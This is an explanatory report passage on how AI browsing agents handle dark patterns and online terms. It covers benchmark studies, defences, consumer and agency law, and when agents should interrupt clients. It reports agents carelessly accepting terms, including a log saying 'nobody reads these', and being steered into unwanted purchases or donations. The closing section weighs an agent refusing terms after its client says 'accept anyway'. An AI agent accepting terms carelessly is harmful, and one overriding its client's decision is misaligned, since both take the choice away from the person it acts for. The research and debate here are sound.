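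The clearest example involving terms is a single log that Cuvin and colleagues published. The page had a button labelled "TLDR: ACCEPT" (short for "too long; didn't read"). Although the agent's instructions had warned it about deceptive designs, it wrote in its reasoning, "Of course, nobody reads these, but I'll humor them", and pressed the button as the most efficient way forward. One log isn't enough to establish how often this happens, but it suggests that models have picked up human habits about terms along with human language.

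### Do agents do worse than people?

Cuvin and colleagues found in December 2025 that agents do far worse. They assembled 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, on pages that contained dark patterns. AI models generated 600 of the tasks, which were those left after human checkers rejected almost 70 per cent of the candidates. The other 100 used saved copies of real websites. Agents could complete every task without falling for the dark pattern.

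On the generated pages, a simple agent running GPT-4o, GPT-5 or either of two Gemini 2.5 models fell for the design in 71 to 79 per cent of attempts. Two agents that were more fully developed fell for it somewhat less often, 68 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 60 per cent with OpenAI's o3. The 200 people the researchers recruited fell for it 31 per cent of the time. On the real pages, the rates were 55 to 71 per cent for agents and 33 per cent for people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated pages, the agents completed nearly every task and never produced the unwanted result, so the dark patterns were clearly the cause of the failures.

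Guo and colleagues found that agents fell for deceptive designs, known as dark patterns, about as often as people did. Their study, first released in October 2025, covered 313 tasks on 55 live websites, including shops, restaurants and travel companies. A browser extension inserted the dark patterns as each page loaded, and 25 of the 29 human participants thought the patterns were part of the sites. Overall, the five agents fell for 32 to 38 per cent of the designs and the people for 32.5 per cent. The rates varied much more between designs than between people and agents.

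| Design | People who fell for it | Agents that fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| Information hidden behind a click | 82% | 85–92% |
| Pre-selected option | 56% | 63–87% |
| Trick wording | 53% | 48–66% |
| Disguised advertisement | 40% | 16–55% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 14% | 0–35% |
| Wording that shames people who refuse | 15% | 3–17% |
| Apparently compulsory extra step | 8% | 8–17% |

The first row is closest to the problem of unread terms. In one example, a product page had a line inviting visitors to see an extra fee, but the amount appeared only after a click. Anyone who never clicked counted as deceived. So in roughly nine cases out of ten, agents did not open relevant information when the task did not require it. The human participants, who were mostly young and well educated, did little better.

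Agents did worse than people on pre-selected options, but the gap could be due to chance. The percentage for each design comes from a few dozen attempts, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no design on which any agent differed significantly from people.

People fell for about the same share of dark patterns in both studies, but the agents' results differed. The choice of models explains little of the difference, since both studies included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks probably matter more. Agents fell for 60 to 94 per cent of the popularity claims on the generated pages in *DECEPTICON* but for only 6 or 7 per cent of those in *SusBench*. In the *SusBench* example, the claim accompanied a free trial that was unrelated to the errand, and the agent could decline it by pressing "No, thanks". In at least some *DECEPTICON* errands,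 the agent had to find the "best" product, and a model might reasonably take popularity as evidence of quality. Boxes that obtain unwanted consent are usually unrelated to the errand too, so the lower overall rate in *SusBench* is more relevant to terms, although both agents and people did badly on its pre-selected options.

*SusBench* also removed a safeguard that some agents have. OpenAI's agent often stopped to ask for confirmation, and the researchers had another model answer "yes" each time, though a real client might have refused. Tang and colleagues recorded such pauses separately in a September 2025 study. Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user before accepting terms of service. OpenAI's Operator also stopped before creating an account or sharing a location. The four agents that ran general-purpose models through Browser Use had no such safeguard, and all four failed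 on the pre-ticked box. The study reports only one outcome for each agent on each page, so it shows that the safeguard existed but not how reliable it was.

### Do stronger models resist better?

Evidence from 2025 suggested that larger models and more reasoning do not protect agents from deceptive page designs, known as dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues compared four sizes of the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL. The smallest fell for roughly 40 per cent of the dark patterns and the largest for 74 per cent. When they raised the limit on Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning from 256 tokens to 16,384, the share of dark patterns it fell for rose from about 38 to 71 per cent. More reasoning made little difference with o3.

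This pattern arises partly because an agent has to be fairly competent to reach the deceptive design. The smallest Qwen model completed only 12 per cent of its errands and the largest 39 per cent. Ersoy and colleagues found the same effect in an October 2025 study, for which they built a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site with 14 dark patterns that could be switched on and off. Six agents fell for a single dark pattern 41 per cent of the time on average. Skyvern and Browser Use, two of the agents that completed the most errands, fell for 72 and 69 per cent. Agent-E fell for only 12 per cent, but it completed few errands. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which weak agents had avoided the dark pattern but failed the errand. In most, the agent had got stuck at a pop-up or given up before reaching the dark pattern.

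Ersoy and colleagues made eight versions of a pop-up for a premium subscription, changing its appearance, its code or both. One version replaced the words on the buttons with pictures of the words. Three agents had always failed this task and continued to fail it. The other three completed it less often, and none of them fell for the pop-up more often. When only the code changed, Browser Use's success rate dropped by 83 per cent and it fell for the pop-up 42 per cent less often. When only the appearance changed, its success rate dropped by 17 per cent and it fell for the pop-up as often as before. So an agent that has trouble reading a pop-up is more likely to stall than to agree, though each agent had only three runs per version. The researchers also tested three agents with and without screenshots, and two of them fell for more dark patterns with screenshots.

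Several dark patterns together were more effective than one. Browser Use ignored a political donation request on the news site when the request appeared alone. When three pop-ups were also present, the agent opened several at once, clicked on elements underneath them and pressed "donate now".

Gemini completed fewer errands with 16,384 reasoning tokens than with 2,048 and still fell for more dark patterns, so weakness does not explain the result. The air fryer example suggests that longer reasoning may give a false claim more chances to influence the decision.

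In a September 2026 study, Li and colleagues built nine imitation marketplaces and gave agents shopping tasks that each had exactly one best product. They then added eight kinds of steering, including paid placement, charges revealed late in the purchase, pre-selected extras and claims of scarcity, none of which misstated a price or any other fact about a product. Agents using models from five families bought the best product in 79 per cent of attempts without the steering and 17 per cent with it.

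Newer models did better. On the general shopping site with steering on and little reasoning, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it in 12 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 52 per cent. More reasoning raised Sol's score to 90 per cent and GPT-5.5's to about 50 per cent. Reasoning may help more here than in *DECEPTICON* because the facts were true and the agent only had to find them. But when the researchers enlarged the catalogue to 2,112 products, Sol bought the best one in 90 per cent of attempts without steering and in none of 50 with it, stopping each time on the first of 88 pages of results.

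The main evidence on models released in 2026 concerns shopping choices, not consent. When pre-selected extras were the only steering on the site, they reduced Sol's score by no more than 10 percentage points. That is encouraging, but the score depended on which product the agent bought, so an agent could score well even if it also accepted an insurance policy or bad terms.

### What defences achieve

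The simplest defence is to warn the agent. Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agent's instructions, which lowered the average rate at which four models fell for them from 75 to 63 per cent. The warning helped mostly with urgency and popularity claims, which are easy to see, and less with the covert designs that usually obtain consent. Ersoy and colleagues tried three increasingly specific warnings in two scenarios. The most effective one explained how to avoid the particular dark pattern on the page. It cut the rate by about 32 per cent, but agents still fell for the pattern 43 per cent of the time. Hardly any clients could write such a warning, because they would have to know about the trick already.

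A general warning that a site is deceptive seems to give an agent little protection. *DECEPTICON* reports a small test of the open model GLM-4.5V in which the website's address described the site as evil and trying to trick the visitor. The model fell for 65 per cent of the dark patterns, compared with 67 per cent with an ordinary address.

A second model can inspect each page and tell the agent what kind of dark pattern it contains. This reduced the dark patterns' success rate by 29 percentage points, to 46 per cent, still higher than the rate for humans who had no warning. The test assumed that the inspecting model was always right. When Cuvin and colleagues measured detection separately, four models identified the dark pattern at least once in 63 to 73 per cent of tasks. If a warning helps only when the inspecting model finds the dark pattern, the improvement would shrink to about 19 points.

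Li and colleagues got larger gains by changing the agent's procedure. Before browsing, the model had to turn the client's request into a fixed list of requirements. Before buying, it could use a tool to check whether it had searched enough and whether any facts were missing. On the general shopping site, this raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 12 to 67 per cent, while similar advice in the instructions raised it only to 30. With the large catalogue, Sol's score rose from 0 to 80 per cent. The procedure made Terra's errands take about 2.6 times as long, and it hardly helped Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, until the researchers gave that model special training. Nobody has tried the procedure on consent boxes, but it might work there because a list of the client's requirements would make an unrequested insurance policy easy to spot.

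Human supervision helped with some deceptive designs more than others. Tang and colleagues had 22 people do half the tasks themselves and watch recordings of Operator doing the other half. Participants could stop the recording if they disagreed with an action, and letting it play counted as approval. Supervised agents avoided the pre-ticked box in 80 per cent of sessions, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone. For trick questions the figures were 82 and 45 per cent, and for unnecessary requests for information 50 and 25 per cent. The paper describes an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own figures show an improvement in only ten, with four unchanged and two worse. In one of those two, a page falsely implied that visitors had to register, and supervised agents avoided the deception in 25 per cent of sessions, compared with 40 per cent for people alone. Each figure comes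 from about eleven people, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants often avoided the dark pattern without recognising it. They stopped the recording because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They also reported noticing fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone, because they watched the item the agent had selected and paid little attention to the rest of the page. A client who watches her agent closely may well object when it clicks "I agree", but may not notice a box it leaves untouched.

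### What the law says about agreement obtained this way

California has the most direct rule. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". The state's regulations require symmetrical choices, so refusing must not take longer than accepting. A banner that offers only "Accept all" and "More information" fails this requirement, and the cookie pop-up that Ersoy and colleagues built, with its rejection button several clicks away, would very probably fail too. But the Act concerns consent to the use of personal data and does not cancel contracts, so it would not release a Californian client from an insurance policy.

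American contract law has no separate doctrine for dark patterns. A client would have to argue, as Katherine Chabolla did against ClassPass, that the page failed the ordinary tests of notice and assent. The client could also claim misrepresentation if the page stated something false, but that claim is harder to make when the words are accurate and only the layout is misleading.

American regulators have wider powers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A 2010 federal law also requires online sellers to get express informed consent before charging for a subscription that renews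 automatically. The Commission relied on both laws when it accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent, and Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, but many state laws give them a similar claim.

In the European Union, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission applied the article in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including the misleading design of its blue "verified" badge.

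Article 25 covers less than its wording suggests. It applies to platforms that publish material for their users, such as marketplaces and social networks, so it does not cover a hotel's own booking page. It also exempts small firms and excludes practices that the EU's consumer and data protection laws already cover, including most of the tricks an ordinary shopper meets. A breach leads to a fine but does not end any contract.

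Older consumer law therefore protects the client in Lisbon better. The Consumer Rights Directive lets her recover the €19 for the insurance. It also requires traders to label an order button clearly to show that pressing it creates an obligation to pay, and an order placed through a button without that label does not bind the consumer. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that are likely to mislead the average consumer into a decision she would not otherwise have made. Since 2022, national laws have had to offer victims remedies such as compensation or, where appropriate, ending the contract.

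The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill the remaining gaps. The Commission finished a review of consumer law in October 2024, held a public consultation from July to October 2025, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so new duties are probably years away. Guo and colleagues argue that regulators should focus on covert designs, such as hidden information, pre-selection and trick wording, because overt pressure had little effect on people or agents.

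### Can a site break these rules by deceiving only software?

All these laws protect people or firms, which they call consumers, users or recipients of a service. Regulators can still apply them with little difficulty when a page would also mislead a human visitor. The American test is whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and a regulator can apply it to the page without asking who visited. The European rule on pre-ticked boxes also depends on what the trader did.

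The difficult case is a page that looks honest to people. Suppose the button on the Lisbon site reads "Add insurance" on the screen, but its label in the page's code reads "Continue". An agent that relies on the code would buy the policy, while a sighted person would not. The trick would also deceive some blind customers, whose screen readers speak the same hidden label, and a regulator could bring an ordinary deception case on their behalf. This is purely a software problem only if the design depends on a quirk of agents, like the box that cut off the word "Advertisement" in *SusBench*.

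The American unfairness test might still apply, because the injury falls on the client even if she never saw the page. The site's owner would answer that she could have avoided the loss by booking the room herself or checking the order. That answer is fairly strong while few people use agents, but it will weaken if delegating purchases becomes normal. California's definition of a dark pattern depends on an interface's effect on "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", and a site that diverts the agent carrying out the client's choice has impaired that choice. Under the state's regulations, intent is relevant but not decisive, and an interface may count as a dark pattern if the business knows of its effect and does not correct it. A company would therefore be taking a risk if it left a page unchanged after its sales data showed that agents almost always kept a particular extra.

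Article 25 protects any "natural or legal person" who uses the platform, which seems to include a client who uses a marketplace through an agent. Its ban on impairing free and informed decisions does not require that the client herself be deceived. Both readings are plausible but appear to be untested in court.

A drafter that relied on the agent's click would also find it awkward to argue that it had deceived nobody. To hold the client to the insurance, it must treat the click as her act. If the software is her instrument for that purpose, misleading it is a way of misleading her. English criminal law addressed a similar problem in the Fraud Act 2006. Courts had doubted whether anyone could deceive a machine, so the Act provides that a person can make a false representation to a system or device, with or without human intervention. Consumer law in most places has no equivalent provision,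 although a legislature could easily add one.

A court or regulator would still need to decide how easily an agent can be misled before the agent, rather than the page, is at fault. Human customers are judged against a reasonable or average consumer, but there is no equivalent average agent. Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents on the same four websites and found that they fell for between 12 and 72 per cent of the dark patterns, depending on the agent.

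## Must the agent read the terms and report unusual clauses?

An AI agent can read a hotel's booking conditions for a few cents, but no American or European statute yet appears to require the agent, or the company that supplies it, to do so. The closest settled law covers human agents who do similar tasks for a client.

### What a human agent owes

Section 8.08 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires a legal agent to use the care, competence and diligence that agents normally use in similar circumstances. If he has or claims special skills, he must meet the standard of people with those skills. Under section 8.09, he must also stay within his actual authority and follow the client's lawful instructions. Section 8.11 requires him to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows or should know, if he has reason to know that the client would want them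 or if they matter to his work. The client can tell him she doesn't want to hear them.

Suppose a human assistant had booked the room in Lisbon. Section 8.09 would have required him to untick the insurance box, because the client had asked only for a room. If he had seen the €500 charge for arriving after midnight and known that she landed at 11.30 p.m., section 8.11 would have required him to tell her. It is less clear whether he had to look for the charge. An ordinary assistant might check the cancellation rules and ignore the rest, while a professional travel agent would probably know that small hotels sometimes charge for late arrivals. The duty to report covers what an agent "should know", so an agent cannot avoid it by failing to read what a careful agent would have read.

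Some professionals must do more than disclose. The California Department of Real Estate lists duties for real estate agents to fully disclose material facts and to "explain" and "counsel" about them. By that standard, an AI agent that only pasted the full booking conditions into a chat window would fall short, because it would not have explained them or advised the client.

### Who would owe the duty

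Software cannot owe a duty, so any duty to read the terms and report unusual clauses would have to fall on a person or company. A travel agent or purchasing manager who uses an AI agent for her work keeps her own duty of care to her client or employer, and the software is only a tool for performing it. When a client uses an AI agent directly, the agent provider is the obvious candidate to owe the duty.

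Agency law would impose the full set of duties on the provider if it had agreed to act on the client's behalf and under her control. A provider will answer that it only sold her a tool, and that selling tax software doesn't make a company its customers' accountant. That answer is weaker if the provider advertises an assistant that "acts for you", runs it on its own computers and decides when the assistant must stop and ask her. Courts look at the relationship as well as the contract's label, but they would have to go some way beyond existing cases to find an agency here.

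European consumer law is a more promising basis. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a digital service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect given the supplier's public statements, and the supplier cannot contract out of this. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 adds a term to every consumer contract for services requiring the trader to use reasonable care and skill. EU law on unfair practices also refers to "professional diligence", which Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains as the special skill and care that a trader may reasonably be expected to exercise towards consumers. A provider that promised to check the small print and then didn't would struggle to defend itself under any of these rules. If it had promised only to book hotels, a client would have to prove that people now expect booking agents to read the small print.

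In the United States, much depends on the provider's own terms of service, which the client also accepted, very probably without reading them. These terms commonly disclaim warranties and cap liability.

A provider also faces more legal risk when its agent gives the client false information than when the agent gives her none. If the agent tells her "This hotel has no unusual charges" and that is false, she may rely on the statement and might sue for negligent misrepresentation. If providers could be liable only for false statements, the safest agent for them to sell would be one that never mentioned terms.

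### European proposals

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, published in May 2025, put the duties on the assistant's supplier. The Institute is an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, so its rules are not binding unless a legislature adopts them. The rules treat a digital assistant as a tool and distinguish the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from the consumer's contract with the business the assistant buys from.

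At the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the rules' drafters, described their main articles. Article 6 requires the supplier to have the assistant ask the consumer for confirmation or give her a chance to object, or else to let her opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and require the supplier to warn users once it learns that a trading partner is problematic. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from what she could reasonably expect.

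Article 15 comes closest to a duty to report bad terms, but it concerns bad traders. It would help with a scheme like Tone Fit Pro's hidden subscription only once the supplier had learned of it, whereas a human agent is responsible for what he should have known. An honest hotel with one harsh clause would hardly count as a problematic trading partner. Article 22 would do little about the €500 charge either, because a client who sends an assistant to book a room expects it to accept the booking conditions.

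Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, asked at the webinar whether treating assistants as tools really differed from treating them as agents, given how many agent-like features the rules contain. Her doubt seems justified, since duties to warn a client and to manage conflicts of interest are much of what a human agent owes under the Restatement. She also thought that some of the liability rules might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission had a similar concern about rigid obligations. The European Law Institute is now working with UNCITRAL on model contract terms based on the rules. The project runs until March 2027, according to the Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

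The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes Article 26, which would require a consumer to choose how much freedom a shopping agent has when she first uses it. She could choose to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria she sets, or none. According to *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, from the Czech trade site CIOtrends, the agent would have to give her basic information before she confirms, including the price and the trader's identity. That basic information might well not include a late-arrival charge in the booking conditions.

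The European proposal is much stricter about conflicts of interest. If anyone pays the provider for proposing a contract, or the provider has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must tell the client and get her confirmation, even if she chose full autonomy. William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, human agents similarly may not take a benefit from a third party without the client's informed consent. But section 8.06 allows her to consent in advance to a specified type of transaction, while the proposal would make the agent ask about each conflicted contract.

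The effect of this rule would depend on details that the negotiations may settle. CIOtrends reports doubts about whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as payment for proposing the contract. William Fry notes that a shop's own assistant, which always has an interest in the sale, might never be able to buy from the shop's catalogue unprompted. Financial services are outside Article 26, so the rule would probably cover the client's hotel booking but not her travel insurance.

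According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), any breach of the new duties would automatically be an unfair commercial practice, and the Act would apply twelve months after it entered into force. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The current proposal leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law. William Fry concludes that it also leaves to national law the question of what an agent owes a consumer when a purchase goes wrong.

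### How much should a client be able to expect?

On the least demanding view, the agent only has to do what the client would have done herself. This fits the treatment of software as a tool and would address Tang and Staudenmayer's worries about cost. The best argument for it comes from Ayres and Schwartz, who hold that unread terms do no harm if they are roughly what the customer expects. A client who pays for a booking service has not asked for a legal review, and a provider liable for every missed clause would charge her for that review.

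Clients skip the terms because reading them takes too long, but an agent that can read them for a few cents doesn't have that excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Working radios would have picked up the storm warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. By that reasoning, a provider could not excuse an agent that skips terms on the ground that other agents do too. This is only an analogy, since the case was not about agency and section 8.08 gives more weight to what agents normally do.

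Some AI researchers already expect agents to review terms and flag problems. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* counts it as a failure if an agent signs a lease without reviewing it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a three-day workshop of 30 experts. Its proposed research directions include agents that flag unfair or unreasonable actions and alert people before risky decisions. The main objection is that reading takes an agent little effort, while false warnings and demands on the client's time are a much greater burden. The ease of reading therefore justifies a duty to read much better than it justifies a duty to report everything.

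An agent that reads the terms but doesn't report unusual clauses could even leave a client worse off than if it hadn't read them. If a court imputed the agent's knowledge to her, it would treat her as knowing about the €500 charge even though she had never heard of it. A duty to read therefore needs an accompanying rule about reporting.

The most demanding view is that an agent should be as loyal to its client as a lawyer or trustee must be. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues argued in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that designers should build systems to put their users' interests first and disclose conflicts. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, uses agency law and the economics of delegation to show why ordinary safeguards may fail. An employer can control a human agent through pay, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that makes decisions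 at great speed and scale in ways nobody can interpret. A client who cannot check what her agent does has to be able to rely on its loyalty.

Loyalty to the client does not determine how many documents an agent should read. A provider with no commissions or commercial partners could still build a careless agent. The better position combines parts of the last two views. An agent should read the terms whenever the few cents this costs are trivial for the purchase, and its provider should disclose every payment that might influence the agent. A separate test is needed to decide what the agent should then report.

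### What agent providers publish

The large providers have mostly had their agents ask before accepting terms. Anthropic's developer documentation for computer use, first published in 2024, advises developers to have a person confirm any task that needs affirmative consent, such as accepting cookies or agreeing to terms of service. Tang and colleagues saw Anthropic's agent stop for this reason in their 2025 tests.

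When Google showed its experimental browsing agent Project Mariner in December 2024, it told reporters that the agent would not accept cookies or terms of service, so that users stayed in control. Google's sample developer instructions for the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model of October 2025 require the model to ask before it accepts terms of service, privacy policies or cookie banners. OpenAI's rule for Operator was broader. According to the January 2025 system card, OpenAI trained the agent to ask before any action with effects outside the conversation, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and the agent did so in roughly nine out of ten cases where it should have. Providers revise these rules often, sometimes with each new model.

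None of these rules requires the agent to read anything. A client who sees the message "This site asks you to accept its terms. Continue?" knows no more than if she had visited the site herself, and she will very likely press yes. Jenkins and colleagues warn against reducing oversight to a human who is nominally "in the loop". A supervisor needs the power to intervene and enough information to understand what she is approving, but this message lets the client intervene without giving her that information.

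The agent's question may also weaken the client's legal position, because it tells her that terms exist. American courts protect people from badly placed notices only if they did not know of the terms. An agent that asks the question without reading the terms could therefore help bind her to a €500 charge that the page's design alone would not have made enforceable.

British payment rules require the customer's "active consent" at the point of sale. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, Downes gives this as the main reason fully autonomous shopping agents were not readily available in the UK when she wrote. The requirement makes a client look at the price before paying, but by then the agent may already have opened an account and accepted its terms.

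### When a clause is worth an interruption

One approach is for the agent to interrupt the client if the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of asking. If she needs two minutes to read and answer a question and values her time at $30 an hour, each question costs her $1.

Suppose a client's agent finds a non-refundable air fare of $400. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the client will cancel, her expected loss is 0.10 × $400 = $40, so the agent should ask her before accepting. The airline's terms also contain an arbitration clause. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the clause will cost her $2,000, the expected loss is $0.20, so the agent should accept it without interrupting her.

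The $40 is the loss at risk, though, and asking the client will rarely save all of it. Suppose a refundable ticket costs $25 more. Half of the agent's clients are certain to travel and the other half have a 20 per cent chance of cancelling, so the average chance is 10 per cent. The agent can't tell which kind of client it has.

| What the agent does | Cost to a client certain to travel | Expected cost to a client with a 20% chance of cancelling | Average |
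|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the non-refundable ticket without asking | $0 | $80 | $40 |
| Buys the refundable ticket without asking | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Asks, and the client picks the cheaper option for her | $0 | $25 | $12.50 |

Asking the client saves $12.50 compared with the better of the two choices the agent could make without asking, or $11.50 after the cost of the question. All the saving comes from the client knowing something the agent does not. If her calendar showed that the trip was for her sister's wedding, the agent might reasonably decide alone.

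In Lisbon, the late-arrival charge had an expected loss of €5 to €25, depending on how likely the client was to arrive late. That would justify asking her a question that costs her about €1, provided there is another room she might prefer. The agent doesn't need to ask about the insurance, because it can untick the box.

False warnings raise the cost of asking. If only 38 per cent of warnings are correct, as in the earlier example of an agent that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless clauses, the client answers an average of 2.6 questions for each one that matters, at a cost of about $2.60. The air fare is still easily worth asking about. The decision on the arbitration clause depends more on the agent's guesses. Nobody knows the chance of a serious dispute with a particular airline with any precision, and if it were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $4 and the agent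 would have to ask.

### Where the calculation fails

No single arbitration clause justifies asking the client a question that costs $1, but a firm whose agents accept 500 of them a year faces an expected loss of $100. The agent should therefore count similar clauses across all its errands and ask once about the whole group. Even where every seller has the same clause, the client may be able to opt out in writing, which none of the guardians in *A.A. v. Roku* did. An agent with a general instruction to opt out could send the letter every time for almost nothing.

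The $2,000 in the example stands for money that the client might fail to recover, but some rights can't sensibly be priced. A tenant who believes that her landlord discriminated against her may want a public hearing more than compensation, and private arbitration would not give her one. Many people would find it absurd to be asked how much they would pay to keep the right to go to court, and poorer clients would name lower figures for the same right. The duty in section 8.11 of the Restatement avoids this problem because it depends on whether the client would wish to have the facts, not on what they are worth. An agent can follow it by learning once which rights the client wants to hear about.

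A third kind of harm falls on all of a seller's customers together. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a California couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. The contract required customers to arbitrate individually, and the US Supreme Court enforced it despite a California rule against such clauses. Hardly anyone brings a claim over $30 alone, so a clause that bars group claims can make a small overcharge safe for the seller. If a million customers each lose $30, the total is $30 million, but an agent that considers only its own client will see a tiny risk and keep quiet. Interrupting a million clients would not help much. The agent's provider is better placed to act, because it can see the same clause across all its clients' errands and could publish a rating or complain to a regulator.

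### Clients who stop reading warnings

The calculation also doesn't account for how each unnecessary question makes the next one easier to ignore. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to Accept?* (2010) tested variations of a consent request on some 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the request looked like a software licence, the more readily people accepted it, apparently because years of seeing licence screens had made accepting them a habit.

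People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) covers more than 25 million security warnings in two web browsers. Google Chrome users clicked through 70 per cent of the warnings about a site's security certificate, which often have harmless causes, but fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing. The warnings also differed in design, so false alarms may not fully explain the gap, but the results suggest that rare and specific warnings keep much of their effect.

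In 2025 Anthropic described the same problem among users of Claude Code, its programming agent. They had to approve so many actions that they might stop paying attention, which Anthropic called "approval fatigue". It responded by confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer where most actions could do no harm, which cut the number of approval requests by 84 per cent in its internal use.

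An invented example shows how fatigue raises the threshold. Suppose a client gets one important warning a month, worth $40 to her if she reads it, and 20 trivial ones. If the trivial warnings reduce the chance that she reads the important one from 90 to 50 per cent, they cost her 0.40 × $40 = $16, or 80 cents each. This raises the cost of each trivial warning from $1 to $1.80. A provider that wants to avoid blame will ignore this extra cost, because it can point to every warning it gave, while the client bears any loss from not reading them.

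### Asking first, standing preferences and later reports

Asking the client before each contract suits large or irreversible commitments, especially where the client knows something the agent cannot find out. It also matches what people currently want from agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) summarises a report by four British regulators, in which one survey found that 66 per cent of consumers trust AI to compare prices but only 11 per cent trust it to place an order. In another, 60 per cent said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. People worried most about actions they could not undo, such as an unauthorised payment. These answers describe what people think they would do, and attitudes may change as more people use such agents. But asking every time would remove much of the reason for having an agent, and a cheap fare may be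 gone before the client replies.

Standing preferences reduce the number of questions the agent has to ask. A client might tell her agent never to accept a subscription that renews automatically, to opt out of arbitration wherever possible, and to ask about any possible charge above €50 that is not in the price. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would support this by letting consumers set criteria for the contracts they want to confirm. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) gives a maximum price and a time limit as examples. A maximum price would not have protected the client in Lisbon, because the room cost €268 and the €500 charge was in the conditions.

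Preferences work only for problems that the client foresaw. Most people will probably keep the default settings, so the provider will decide what the agent reports to them. If the provider sets those defaults in its own standard terms, clients will have accepted them without reading them. A provider could adapt Ayres and Schwartz's proposal for sellers by surveying its clients and making the agent report, by default, the terms that are worse than they expect. One survey would cover every site that the agent visits, whereas the original proposal needs one from each large seller.

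Reporting a clause after accepting the terms takes the least of the client's attention, but it protects her only if she can still change something. She often can with the $400 air fare. US rules require an airline that takes a booking at least a week before departure either to let the passenger cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or to hold the fare for a day without payment. If the airline offers the refund, telling her on the evening of the purchase protects her as much as asking her beforehand. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but it excludes accommodation booked for specific dates, so her agent in Lisbon has to ask about the late-arrival charge before it presses "Book now".

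A report sent after the agent has accepted the terms also has legal effects. If the client learns from it that the agent opened an account on certain terms, and she keeps using the account, the drafter has good evidence that she ratified the deal. She can no longer argue that she never knew of the terms, so the report should tell her how to cancel and by what date.

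## May the agent refuse terms its client wants accepted?

People use the word "refusal" for four things an agent might do about a bad clause. When booking a hotel in Lisbon, the agent could stop before "Book now" and ask the client about the €500 charge for arriving after midnight. It could untick the insurance box and carry on with the booking. It could book another hotel that has no late charge. Or it could refuse to press the button even after the client has read its warning and told it to accept.

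The agent overrides a decision the client has made only if it refuses after she says "accept anyway." If it asks her about the terms, she still decides, and if it declines the insurance, it stays within the task she gave it. Because she asked for a room in Lisbon without naming a hotel, the agent is also free to switch hotels. Switching would go too far if she had named one.

### Autonomy and loyalty

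The argument from autonomy is that a client may make a bad bargain if she wants to, and that she could have accepted the same terms without the agent. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do or avoid anything. Interfering with a person's liberty for the sake of her welfare breaches this principle and is usually called paternalism, as in Gerald Dworkin's "Paternalism" (1972).

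Seana Shiffrin's "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000) describes paternalism as putting one's own judgment in place of another person's, on a matter that is hers to decide, because one thinks one's own judgment is better. An agent that refuses terms for its client's own good fits this description, even if she can still visit the page and accept them herself. But Shiffrin also argues that people can decline to assist an exploitative deal simply because they don't want to take part in exploitation. A human assistant could give that reason. It is doubtful that software has a conscience to protect, so the reason would have to be the provider's, and a provider that refuses a clause refuses it for all its clients at once.

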